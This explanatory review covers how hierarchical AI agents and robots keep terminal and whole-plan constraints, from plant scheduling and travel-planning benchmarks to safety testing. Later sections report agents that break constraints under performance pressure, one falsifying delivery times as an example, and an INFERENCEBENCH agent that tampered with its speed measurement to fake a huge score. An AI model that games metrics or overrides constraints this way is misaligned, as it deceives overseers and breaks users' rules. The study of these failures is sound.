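Bloor, White and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Terminal Constraints in Data-Driven Demand Response Scheduling*, studied a handover problem for an air separation plant, which makes nitrogen and uses a lot of electricity. The plant can save money by producing more when power is cheap, storing the surplus as a liquid, and drawing on the tank when power is expensive. Over a single three-day schedule, the cheapest plan tends to finish with too little in the tank, so the next schedule starts without a reserve. The schedule therefore has a terminal constraint on the amount in storage.

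The simulated plant has two levels of control. A learning agent sets a production target every hour, and a predictive controller adjusts the compressor and other equipment to meet it. The agent has trouble learning the terminal constraint because a decision on the first day may cause a shortage that appears only on the third. DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, at first ran the tank down to save money.

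Bloor and colleagues added subgoals for the amount in storage at different times. They divided the tank into 40 levels and the 72 hours into 16 periods of about 4.5 hours. Leaving out the first period gives 600 subgoals. The method estimates the reward for moving between subgoals in neighbouring periods from recorded runs, then works backwards from the end to find each subgoal's value. A low tank level near the end gets a poor value, which carries back to earlier decisions in about 15 steps instead of 72. The agent receives extra reward for moving towards subgoals with higher values.

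The method also discards subgoals from which no recorded run reached the final period. This is similar to searching for recoverable states but weaker, because a run can reach the final period with an almost empty tank. Only the estimated values steer the agent towards a tank that is full enough.

They trained each version for 80 simulated episodes of 72 hours, with five repetitions.

| Version | Steps to near-best performance | Extra computing time |
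|---|---|---|
| Subgoal values learned in advance | under 500 | under 5% |
| Subgoal values learned during training | about 1,000 | about 15% |

DDPG took about 5,000 steps longer. (The first version's speed is hard to reconcile with the listed settings, which start learning only after 1,000 steps, unless the two counts start at different points.) After 40 episodes, DDPG's schedules still ended well short of the required storage, while the version that learned its subgoal values during training ended near the target, with more variation between runs. By episode 80, all the methods generally met the constraint. The subgoals therefore made the constraint much quicker to learn, but standard DDPG also learned to meet it on this problem.

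In preliminary tests, a coarser grid with fewer subgoals made the agent worse at meeting the constraint, while a finer grid with more subgoals needed more data and brought little improvement.

None of this guarantees a full enough tank. The terminal constraint enters training as a reward for finishing near the target and a penalty for low storage during the last four hours, and a large enough saving on electricity could outweigh both. Training also used a single fixed 72-hour record of prices. The subgoals describe only storage and time, leaving temperatures and impurities to the lower level. Two schedules can therefore end at the same subgoal with the plant in different conditions, just as two carts can reach the 8 m mark at different speeds.

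## Language-model agents that split a task into subtasks

Agents built on language models use written instructions as subgoals. These are less precise than the subgoals in the air separation plant, which each specified a time and an amount in the tank. An upper level reads the user's request and writes a prompt for each subtask. A lower level, often the same model with a different prompt, does the subtask by calling tools such as a flight search or a file editor. It then writes a short summary, which the next subtask starts from.

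Designers split tasks this way partly to prevent goal drift, in which an agent gradually loses track of what the user wanted. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which an upper level sets milestones and a lower level works towards them. Other systems compress each finished subtask into a progress note, because the full record is too long and noisy to stay useful. But if a constraint is missing from both the prompt and the note, the agent can't take it into account in the next subtask.

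### Four ways to lose a budget

Suppose a user wants a three-day trip for at most €900, and the upper level creates separate subtasks for travel, the hotel and meals.

| What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| The hotel prompt leaves out the budget | The agent picks a hotel for €700 |
| Every prompt includes the full €900 limit | Travel at €400, a hotel at €450 and meals at €150 all pass, but the trip costs €1,000 |
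| The prompt has the right limit, but pages of search results follow it | The agent stops applying the limit |
| The travel summary leaves out the price | The hotel subtask can't work out how much money is left |

In the second row, each subtask uses the whole budget as its own limit, which is the same mistake as in the delivery robot example. The problems in the other three rows come from passing constraints as text. In a CMDP, a program adds up the costs regardless of what the policy does, but in a language-model agent the limit may exist only as a sentence, which works only if the model receives it, applies it and adds up the costs correctly.

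### Plans that are mostly right

Agents also break constraints on the whole plan when the job is not split between prompts. In *DEEPPLANNING*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave complete planning jobs to single agents, so their results measure planning rather than handovers.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. In a travel task, the agent searches databases of trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes a minute-by-minute schedule with costs. In a shopping task, it fills a cart. Some constraints are local, such as a three-star hotel with a washing machine or a product rated above 4.7. Others cover the whole plan, such as a total budget or a schedule without overlaps. The agent has to discover some constraints, such as a museum being closed that day or a flight having only two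 seats left. In shopping, a more expensive item can make the cart cheaper if it unlocks a coupon. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the data so that every task has exactly one best solution.

For travel, a program makes 21 feasibility checks in eight groups, and the plan earns an eighth of a point for each group in which it passes every check. The groups mix local and whole-plan constraints, with separate groups for opening hours, time conflicts and the cost calculation. A separate score is 1 if the plan meets all the user's requirements and 0 otherwise. The plan counts as fully correct only if both scores are perfect. For shopping, one score is the share of the right products that are in the cart, and a stricter one requires an exact match.

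The table shows the four highest-ranked of the 25 model configurations, plus GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off. All figures are percentages, averaged over four runs.

| Model | Travel: feasibility | Travel: user's requirements | Travel: fully correct | Shopping: right products | Shopping: fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 88.5 | 83.3 | 35.0 | 84.8 | 54.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, with reasoning | 79.3 | 70.9 | 22.7 | 80.0 | 45.0 |
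| GPT-5, high reasoning | 78.7 | 65.9 | 18.9 | 80.4 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1 | 57.7 | 5.9 | 80.6 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 54.3 | 29.9 | 0.4 | 58.6 | 8.6 |

(*DEEPPLANNING* also credits Gemini 3 Flash with 60.0% in shopping, which conflicts with the 51.7% in its table of results.)

Separate errors would produce most of the drop from 88.5% to 35.0%, even without a failure to coordinate. If GPT-5.2 passed each of the eight groups with probability 0.885, independently of the others, it would pass all eight about 38% of the time. Multiplying by 0.833 for the user's requirements gives 31%, close to the actual 35.0%.

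The error analysis is better evidence of trouble with whole-plan constraints. Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Opus, 80 in travel and 60 in shopping, and a run could have several errors. The most common errors were failures to fit the parts into a whole, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. These included overlapping activities and gaps between one day and the next. They also included missing the cheapest combination of coupons, which makes a plan worse but doesn't necessarily break a constraint. The agent violated constraints that the user hadn't stated 86 times in travel and 21 times in shopping, for example by booking four people on a flight with two seats. In other cases it found the right fact and then changed it, for example by listing a ¥100 item at ¥150.

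Looking up more information helped. GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per travel task, while Claude 4.5 Opus made about 73. Scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven, because longer trips required more lookups and each day's choices could affect more of the other days. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score considerably higher.

### Rules that fade as the conversation grows

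An agent may also receive a rule correctly and later stop following it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this by having a model investigate a simulated software fault over many turns. At turn 2, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required it to begin every response with "STATUS:", end it with a tag, and include an incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

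Gamage reports 4,416 trials on 12 models, although the counts for each model add up to 4,776. Results for individual rules are available for only four of the models. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model complied, for the rule where compliance fell most and for one of the requirements.

| Model | No bullet points: turn 5 | turn 16 | turn 25 | Incident number: turn 5 | turn 16 | turn 25 |
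|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 | 33 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60 | 27 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 | 60 | 63 | 37 | 97 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mistral and Qwen clearly show the pattern described in the paper's title, and Gemma doesn't show it at all. An operator who monitored only for the incident number would see nothing wrong with Mistral at turn 25.

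The other rules support the title's claim less well. Compliance with the bans on headings, the first person and "however" stayed at 87% or above in all four models. Compliance with the ban on code blocks fell sharply only in Mistral, from 100% to 53%. Qwen often failed a requirement, adding the closing tag in at most 47% of trials at any turn. The bullet rule was also partly a requirement, since the policy told the model to use numbered lists instead. The evidence that prohibitions in general fade therefore comes mostly from one rule in two or three models.

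Gamage thinks this happens because the policy file gets less weight as more text accumulates after it. Another possibility is that the model copies its own earlier responses. Each "STATUS:" is an example for the next response, and so is each forbidden bullet point, but a response without bullets leaves no such example. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If copying is the cause, repeating the rule may not be enough while the bad examples remain in the context.

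Some trials also gave the model 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools it didn't need, which added about 10,000 tokens. Qwen's compliance with the bullet rule at turn 5 then fell from 60% to 10%. Gamage compared these descriptions with neutral ones of similar length in two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The content of the descriptions, rather than their length, accounted for 62% to 100% of the increase in rule-breaking. This is a reason to give each subtask only the tools it needs.

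The remaining six models were Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. Gamage recorded only whether the model broke any rule for these six and for Gemini and Llama. Without the extra tools, Llama's rule-breaking rate rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25, GPT-4.1's fell from 10% to 3%, and GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial from the start. Several of these models were old when the trials took place in March and April 2026.

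The rules covered only formatting, so they were easy to check automatically. Gamage argues that "never reveal a password" has the same structure, but didn't test it. Developers specifically train models to avoid many harmful actions, and that training may make rules against those actions last longer than a ban on bullet points.

Gamage's main remedy is to repeat the prohibitions before compliance falls to 50%, which happened after about 11 turns in Mistral and 7 in Qwen. This is a poor threshold for a safety rule, since Mistral was already breaking the bullet rule in 27% of trials at turn 5. Gamage does not report testing the remedy. An agent that works in subtasks could easily try it by putting the rules at the top of each new prompt.

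### A shared record that can refuse a booking

A designer can rely less on the model's memory by having a program keep the budget. Bui, Li and Liu (2026), in *HiMAP-Travel*, do this for TravelPlanner, the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues used for MOAE. Their system works in four steps:

1. A coordinator gives each day of the trip a city, a role such as departure or full stay, and a suggested budget. The suggestions add up to no more than the total.
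2. Separate copies of the model plan the days, up to three at a time. None of them sees the others' search results or reasoning.
3. Before a day planner can commit to its choices, a program checks them against a shared record of the money spent, the restaurants and attractions taken, and the means of transport between cities. If a choice would exceed the total budget or repeat a venue, the program refuses it and gives the reason.
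4. If a day can't work, its planner reports the type of problem and the estimated shortfall. The program cancels the other days' work and restores the record, and the coordinator divides the trip again. It gets at most three attempts.

Bui and colleagues state a proposition that assumes only one planner can change the record at a time and the program checks every change first. Under those assumptions, no two planners can commit to conflicting choices, and the record always stays within its limits, whichever day finishes first.

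The proposition doesn't guarantee that the system will find a plan, and it covers only the three things in the record. Routes, timing, types of food, room types and minimum stays depend on the model, and a separate program checks them after the plan is complete. Even the budget guarantee depends on the planners entering the right prices.

The program's budget test is also weaker than the running total for the delivery robot, because it doesn't reserve the minimum cost of the remaining days. With €900 for three days, one planner could commit €600 and another €250, leaving €50 for a day that needs at least €100. The program would reject the last day, and the coordinator would have to start again. This does no harm if nobody has paid for anything yet, and Bui and colleagues assume that tentative bookings can be cancelled for free, but a robot can't recover used battery charge by starting its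 plan again.

The HiMAP-Travel paper compares its system with DeepTravel, which plans the days in order and was trained with the same model, data and tools. On 1,000 test requests, HiMAP-Travel met every constraint in 52.7% of plans and DeepTravel in 44.0%, averaged over four training runs. DeepTravel's best run reached 50.4%. HiMAP-Travel planned a seven-day trip in 72 seconds, compared with 190 for DeepTravel, but its parallel planners used slightly more computing time in total.

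They also removed one part at a time and tested each version on 180 other requests.

| Version | Plans that meet every constraint |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.8% |
| No renegotiation | 48.9% |
| No parallel planning | 45.6% |
| No shared record | 43.2% |
| No coordinator | 39.8% |

Without the record, the share of plans that repeated a venue or otherwise lacked variety rose from 8% to 34%. Removing the coordinator hurt results the most, mainly through overspending, so dividing the budget in advance was useful even though a program enforced the total. Renegotiation made the smallest difference, about seven requests out of 180, because the first division of the trip worked 89% of the time.

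Budget overruns fell from 12.5% with the sequential planner to 4.1% with HiMAP-Travel, although the proposition might suggest there would be none. Some probably remain because the system returns its best attempt even if every attempt at dividing the trip fails, and because the official evaluation may calculate a price differently from the planner.

Bui and colleagues attribute the sequential planner's overspending to goal drift. On five-day trips, the planner was within budget 98% of the time on day 1, 76% on day 3 and 42% on day 5, compared with 91% on day 5 for HiMAP-Travel. But a planner with perfect memory could show the same decline if it spent slightly too much each day, because the excess builds up. The delivery robot likewise failed on its last leg without forgetting anything. The daily figures are also hard to reconcile with an overall overrun rate of 12.5%, unless the two measure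 different things.

### Keeping the user's request in view

A program can check a budget, but many requests contain constraints that are hard to turn into a formula, such as matching the style of an existing presentation. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for everyday office and study tasks that keeps the user's own words available instead. The agent divides a request into at most six subtasks and completes them in order. Each subtask passes on a short answer and any files it produced, but not the full record of its steps. The original request remains the goal throughout. If the text approaches the model's limit, the agent summarises the older steps but leaves the request unchanged.

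After the last subtask, the agent assembles the result and checks it against the original request. If something is missing, it repairs that part without repeating the rest. In one task, a user wanted changes to a presentation about the meanings of flowers. The research subtask succeeded, but the editing subtask failed with a file error. In the final check, the agent found that the presentation was missing and used the research to produce it.

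Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 104 tasks with the language model GLM-5.2. They also ran it without the division into subtasks, without the final check, and without either.

| Version | Average score | Minutes per task | Tasks with full marks | Tasks with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 52 | 9 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 54 | 3 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 51 | 2 |
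| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 58 | 5 |

The final check raised the score as much as the subtasks did and took much less time. Adding subtasks to a system that already had the check raised the score by only 0.017, equivalent to fewer than two tasks out of 104, and took another 24 minutes per task. The full system also scored zero on more tasks than the version with the check alone. For this model and these tasks, a designer with limited time should add the check first.

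None of these versions removed the original request, so the experiment doesn't show how much keeping it helps. The check was lenient. It passed 95 of the 104 results at the first attempt, but only 58 earned full marks, so at least 37 passed with something wrong or missing. The agent tried to repair the nine that failed, and six then passed.

### When one measure crowds out the rest

Repeating a constraint helps only if the agent has lost track of it. An agent may also understand a constraint and break it to do better on something else. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) focuses on this case. The agent has to raise a key performance indicator, and breaking a constraint would help it do so, although the user's instructions are not malicious. An agent responsible for on-time deliveries, for example, might change the recorded times.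 The benchmark builds on earlier findings from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which agents often chose deceptive or harmful actions to increase their rewards.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) examines what agents do when they can't finish a task without breaking a rule. It uses tasks with explicit constraints, such as a budget or a prohibited tool, and varies how much pressure the agent is under. In one setting, the agent is a medical assistant with limited time. The study scores the agent's reasoning on a scale where 0 means that the agent recognises the conflict and refuses, as it does in a low-pressure example. A score of 3 means that it starts to bargain, as in this sample from *Agentic Pressure* (2026): "It is forbidden, but maybe I can check if an exception applies". In a more serious category, the agent overrides the constraint.

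An upper level that can read the lower level's reasoning could treat this kind of bargaining as a warning and change the subtask, as HiMAP-Travel's coordinator does when a day planner reports a shortfall. A day planner that can report failure also has less reason to break a rule than one that must always deliver a plan.

*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) shows how an agent can meet a constraint while defeating its purpose. The agent has two hours to set up a server that runs a given language model as fast as possible. Its score is the speed-up over a slow baseline, with no upper limit. The constraint is that the server must keep at least 95% of the baseline's accuracy on 500 questions. One server appeared to produce 118 million tokens a second because the agent had interfered with the speed measurement. It passed the accuracy test, with 122 correct answers against the required 121.6, and only a separate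 check for cheating caught it. That check rejected 11 of 180 runs.

A designer could make the reward for speed level off above a useful speed, much as the target range for medicine removed the benefit of extra cooling. The agent would then gain nothing extra from an impossible speed, but it might still cheat to reach the useful one.

### Losing a version that worked

Many agents in *INFERENCEBENCH* followed the rules but finished without a usable server. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had to balance three measures of speed. It first tried storing both the model's parameters and its working memory in a compact format. On its fourth attempt, it put both settings back to normal without taking a measurement first. The final launch crashed, and because the agent had changed both settings at once, it couldn't tell what either change had done.

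The record of that run doesn't show that the agent ever had a good server to lose. But across all its runs, Claude Opus 4.6 clearly lost some good ones. Its final servers averaged 3.9 times the baseline speed, counting a failed server as 1. If each run had kept the best valid server it found, the average would have been 7.8. GPT-5.5 would have improved from 4.2 to 6.8, and GLM-5 only from 6.2 to 6.4, because GLM-5 usually kept what worked.

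A working server is a protected condition in the planning sense, but nothing in the task enforced that protection. The agent could have saved each working configuration and returned to it after a failure, much as HiMAP-Travel restores its record. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better with more time, averaging 3.4 times the baseline with two hours and 3.2 times with eight, partly because longer runs more often ended with a failed or invalid server.

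A more detailed prompt did help. Its instructions were to measure a baseline first, change one setting per experiment, record each result, and keep the last 15 minutes for checking the final server.

| Agent | Prompt | Valid final servers | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | 5 of 12 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 11 of 12 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10 of 12 | 5.1 |
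| GPT-5.4 | Detailed | 11 of 12 | 5.5 |

Claude Opus 4.7 had much more room to improve, because most of its servers had failed under the standard prompt. The detailed prompt combines four instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which one made the difference. Both agents still did worse than a simple automated search through the settings, which reached 11.5 times the baseline in the same two hours.

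## Testing whether the split plan keeps its constraints

An agent's score can look good even though the agent broke a constraint, as with the impossibly fast server that passed its accuracy test. Splitting a task into subgoals adds more places where this can happen. A designer can look for them in four steps:

1. Count the runs that finish the task within every cost limit.
2. Start each subgoal from the states in which the previous one really ended.
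3. Make the task longer and harder.
4. Remove the safeguards one level at a time.

The last two steps provoke violations on purpose, so they belong in a simulator or behind a barrier.

### Count the runs that succeed within every limit

For each run, the designer records whether the agent reached the final goal and how much of each cost it incurred. The joint success rate over $N$ runs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{run } j \text{ reaches the goal and } C_{ij}\le d_i \text{ for every cost } i\big],$$

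where $C_{ij}$ is the total of cost $i$ in run $j$, $d_i$ is its limit, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A run also fails if it breaks a constraint that applies at every moment. An idle agent scores zero because it never reaches the goal. The coin-tossing delivery robot, which uses exactly 12 units on average, scores 50%.

The designer has to count the runs that are both successful and safe, because separate rates for success and safety don't determine that number. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) had language models plan household tasks, such as boiling a potato, in scenes with about 12 potential hazards each. A text-based simulator carried out the plans and checked for hazards during and after each task. When prompted to review its plan for hazards first, Gemini-3-pro completed 90.1% of the 243 tasks and avoided every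 hazard in 84.8%. It did both in 78.2% of tasks, but the two separate rates were consistent with any joint rate from 74.9% to 84.8%.

The published percentages convert into counts of four outcomes, which *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends reporting separately.

| Outcome | Gemini-3-pro, with review | GPT-5-mini, no review | GPT-5-mini, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 190 | 129 | 117 |
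| Completed unsafely | 29 | 65 | 31 |
| Failed safely | 16 | 19 | 53 |
| Failed unsafely | 8 | 30 | 42 |

Reviewing GPT-5-mini's plans raised its safety rate from 60.9% to 70.0%, but the number of tasks it completed safely fell. Much of the apparent gain came from tasks it no longer finished.

An agent can usually reach its goal and still rarely keep all its constraints. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that steered an agent through a simulated city, following subgoals along pavements and crossings. The agents reached their destinations in 94.4% of episodes, but only 0.7% of episodes were free of collisions, hazards and traffic violations. The test for a violation-free episode is strict, since a pedestrian who walks into a stationary agent counts as a collision. The designer should therefore report each kind of violation and its severity alongside the share of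 episodes that succeed without any violation.

Testing an agent that does nothing also helps. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), five of 200 robot scenarios registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so an idle agent would have scored 2.5%. An idle agent's constraint violations also show how much harm the surroundings cause on their own.

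### Why the average cost is not enough

Kim and colleagues describe a common safety measure for learned policies, which adds up the cost in each episode and then averages these totals over all episodes. This average doesn't show how many episodes exceeded the limit. The three agents below all have an average cost of 15, below the limit of 25.

| Agent | Cost per run | Average | Runs over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
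| Steady | Always 15 | 15 | 0% |
| Rare large overruns | 10 on 90% of runs, 60 on 10% | 15 | 10% |
| Frequent small overruns | 5 on 60% of runs, 30 on 40% | 15 | 40% |

Adding the spread across training seeds, as researchers often do, doesn't show how much the cost differs between runs of one trained copy. It only measures how much the average cost differs between copies. If an engineer trained five copies of each agent and every copy behaved as in the table, the result for all three agents would be 15 ± 0.

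If a cost can't be negative, its average puts a loose ceiling on the share of runs that reach the limit. With an average of 15 and a limit of 25, the ceiling is 15/25, or 60%. ITES's average of 15.2 in the C-shaped maze is hardly more informative by itself. The designer should publish the share of runs over each limit for every trained copy, along with the largest overrun.

### Start each subgoal where the last one ended

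The delivery robot passes a test of the third leg of its route when it starts with a full battery, but fails when it starts with the charge left after two fast legs. The test results for a subgoal therefore depend on the starting states the designer chooses.

In *Dream What I Can*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a robot system called DreamCan on short segments and whole tasks. Its upper level generates pictures of how the scene should look at each subgoal, and its lower level moves the robot to match them. For the segment test, they replayed the simulator to a recorded subgoal state and handed control to DreamCan. A segment counted as a success if the relevant objects came within 5 cm of their positions at the next recorded subgoal. Success rates were close to 100%. On whole tasks from LIBERO-Long, a set of ten multi-stage manipulation tasks, DreamCan succeeded 91.2% of the time.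 Neither test measured safety, so a robot that knocked something over on the way could still have passed.

Bad handovers may cause this gap, but so may occasional failures within the subgoals. If a task has ten subgoals and the robot completes each with probability 0.991, it completes all ten about 91% of the time, even if every handover is perfect. To separate the two causes, the designer can compare each subgoal's success rate from recorded starts with its rate in whole runs, counting only the runs that reach it. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) uses this kind of comparison. The figures below are invented for a robot that fetches boxes.

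| Subgoal | From recorded starts | In whole runs that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the shelf | 99% | 99% |
| Grip the box | 98% | 88% |
| Drive to the packing table | 99% | 98% |

Based on the recorded starts, 96% of whole runs should succeed, but only 85% do. Nearly all of the difference comes from gripping, so the designer should check how the robot arrives at the shelf. It may be arriving at an angle that the recordings didn't include.

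Several robot studies have found that subtasks succeed less often in sequence than separately. *Long-VLA* (2025) found this drop when it tested a model on the same subtasks both ways. In *UniCross* (2026), a robot hand grasped an object, moved it and then rotated or shifted it within the hand, and the last phase succeeded less often in the sequence than by itself. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) explains that one skill can end in an acceptable state that is outside the range the next skill was trained on.

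*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* collects realistic starting states by saving the full simulator state whenever a subgoal succeeds, then sampling the next subgoal's starts from those states. A safety test also needs the states left by failed subgoals and fallbacks, because the agent has to continue from those too. Each saved state should include how much of each cost limit remains.

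If the test shows a mismatch, the designer can retrain the later subgoal on these states or change how the earlier one ends. *SkillWeave* (2026) changes the ending by sampling several action sequences near the end of a subtask and picking the one that finishes closest to the starting states in the next policy's demonstrations. This makes the next subgoal more likely to work, but a state similar to the demonstrated ones can still have too little battery.

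### Make the task longer and harder

*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulation framework from Holiday Robotics, has robots do one factory job after another without resetting the scene. If the jobs were independent, a robot that completes 95% of single jobs would complete 20 in a row 36% of the time, and one that completes 99% would do so 82% of the time. If a robot's actual rate over 20 jobs is far lower than this calculation predicts, earlier jobs are probably making later ones harder, for example by leaving dropped parts in the way.

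No finite test can show that an agent will stay safe forever. With a 0.1% chance of a violation at each subgoal, the chance of completing 1,000 subgoals without one is about 37%, and it falls further as the number of subgoals grows. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) cites a result showing that repeated small hazards can drive the chance of staying safe to zero unless the agent can reach a region where it is almost certain to remain safe.

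The designer can also divide the same route into ten subgoals instead of five. The distance doesn't change, so an increase in violations points to the handovers or to the way the upper level divides the limits.

**Limits.** Tightening a limit shows whether it affects the agent's behaviour. The correct responses for the delivery robot are easy to work out.

| Limit on charge | Correct response |
|---|---|
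| 12 units | One fast leg, 18 minutes |
| 11 units | One fast leg, 18 minutes |
| 10 units | No fast legs, 21 minutes |
| 8 units | Report before setting off that no plan fits |

If the robot drives the same way with a limit of 10 units as with a limit of 12, something other than the limit determines its speed. The 8-unit test matters because an agent that never refuses a task will sometimes start one it can't finish safely.

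**Disturbances.** *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests testing with sensor errors, delays, weaker actuators, lost network connections and low power. For each fault, the designer records whether the agent detects it, limits the harm and switches to a suitable fallback. Handovers between subgoals are a good time to introduce faults because the controller and the target may both be changing. To test stability, the designer can push the robot during a handover and measure how far it strays, how long it takes to return and whether it then stays in its operating range.

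Delay is easy to miss because many simulators pause while the agent decides. Xu and colleagues ran the same hard routes both with the simulated city paused during decisions and with it running continuously.

| Measure | City paused | City running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without a safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per episode | 3.3 | 40.7 |

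About 34 of the 40.7 collisions happened while the model was still deciding. Giving the models more time to reason raised collisions to 62.0 per episode. The safest model in the paused city was not the safest in the running one. Timing may not explain every difference between the two versions, because their prompts also differed, and the one for the running city encouraged shorter moves.

Designers can also have a program search for scenarios that cause violations, which finds problems faster than random testing. But they can't use those violations to estimate how often the agent fails in normal use, because the search favors difficult scenarios.

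### Remove the safeguards one level at a time

The delivery robot could have a safeguard at each level. The upper level could limit the charge for each leg, and the lower level could allow fast driving only if enough charge would remain for the rest of the route. Either safeguard alone would protect the reserve, so if the designer removes only one at a time, the robot never uses the reserve and both safeguards look unnecessary.

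The designer therefore needs to test four versions: one with both safeguards, one with only the upper, one with only the lower, and one with neither. If the version with neither causes no violations, the test is too easy to show whether the safeguards work. ITES's developers removed safety terms from individual levels and found that both levels contributed.

DreamCan's ablation, which tests versions with parts removed, shows that judging parts separately can be misleading. The system chooses subgoals from recorded videos so that they are evenly spaced, each is reachable from the last, and they make progress on the task.

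| Rules used | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Spacing | 81.8% |
| Spacing and reachability | 74.2% |
| Spacing and progress | 78.0% |
| Reachability and progress | 83.8% |
| All three | 91.2% |

Adding either reachability or progress alone to the spacing rule made the results worse, but adding both made them much better. A designer who tested them one at a time would have rejected both. Safeguards may interact in the same way, though these figures again measure only task success.

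The designer should also record how often each safeguard activates, how quickly, and how often it does so unnecessarily. A safeguard that stops the robot on every run may prevent all violations but also keep the robot from doing most of its work.

### How many runs are enough

If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

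$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs with no violations | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

300 clean runs support a violation rate below about 1%. For a robot that makes 20 runs a day, a 1% rate would still mean a violation every five days on average. If the designer allows one violation in the test, it takes about 473 runs to support the same 1% limit. The designer has to choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good makes the calculation invalid.

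CoSHRL's violation rate at the tightest limit in its first maze was four in 100 runs. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.1% to 9.9%.

Comparing two versions takes more runs. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for physical systems, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the same calculation, distinguishing violation rates of 4% and 2% takes about 1,140 runs per version. An ablation with 20 runs per version could therefore miss the effect of a safeguard that halves the violation rate.

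These figures assume that the runs are independent, but jobs that share a scene are not independent, because one dropped part can spoil several of them. If a robot does 20 jobs in each of 15 separate runs, the designer has 300 jobs but only 15 independent runs. Even if none of those runs has a violation, the true share of runs with a violation could be as high as 18%.

### What current tests measure and leave out

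Kim and colleagues find that the main benchmarks for long robot tasks, such as CALVIN and LIBERO, score the final outcome. RoboEval also measures collisions and slipping objects, but doesn't record when the risk began or whether a safeguard responded. Other tests cover only one part of the agent, such as its ability to reject a dangerous plan, and a good score on one part doesn't mean the other parts will do well. A high recovery rate can also hide how much time and energy recovery took and whether further violations occurred during it.

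Newer benchmarks measure success and safety together. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on web, phone and robot tasks. Even the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks safely. In the worst case, an agent completed 41% of its tasks but acted unsafely while doing so.

| Benchmark | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CALVIN, LIBERO | Completion of multi-stage tasks | Harm on the way |
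| CAPSafe | Success and hazards, during and after the task | Perception, movement and delays |
| RT-Safe | Arrival, collisions, hazards and traffic violations in real time | Physical hardware |
| BeSafe-Bench | Success and safety, separately and together | Effects that carry over between tasks, because each starts from a fresh copy |
| HolidayFactory | Completed and failed jobs, speed, violations and energy, without resets | A comparison of policies, which it has not yet made |

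Most of these safety scores count hazardous events and don't check whether the subgoals together stay within a shared limit. Travel-planning benchmarks do check a total budget, but only for plans that aren't executed. A designer whose robot has a battery limit will usually have to add a check on total battery use. Safety tests for embodied agents are also concentrated in simulated households, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

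Many evaluations also use too few runs. *RoboLab* (2026) runs each policy ten times per task, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about single tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and their evaluation, reports that a benchmark with hundreds of test sets used only one training seed and one evaluation seed per method.

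### From symptom to cause

A violation often appears several subgoals after the mistake that caused it. To find the mistake, the designer can restart the simulator from each saved handover state and run the most cautious policy available. The mistake lies between the last state from which that policy can finish safely and the first from which it can't, which for the delivery robot is during leg two.

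Some symptoms appear before the plan violates a constraint. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that repeated replanning can mean safety margins are shrinking, even if no single event counts as a failure. The table lists where to look first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
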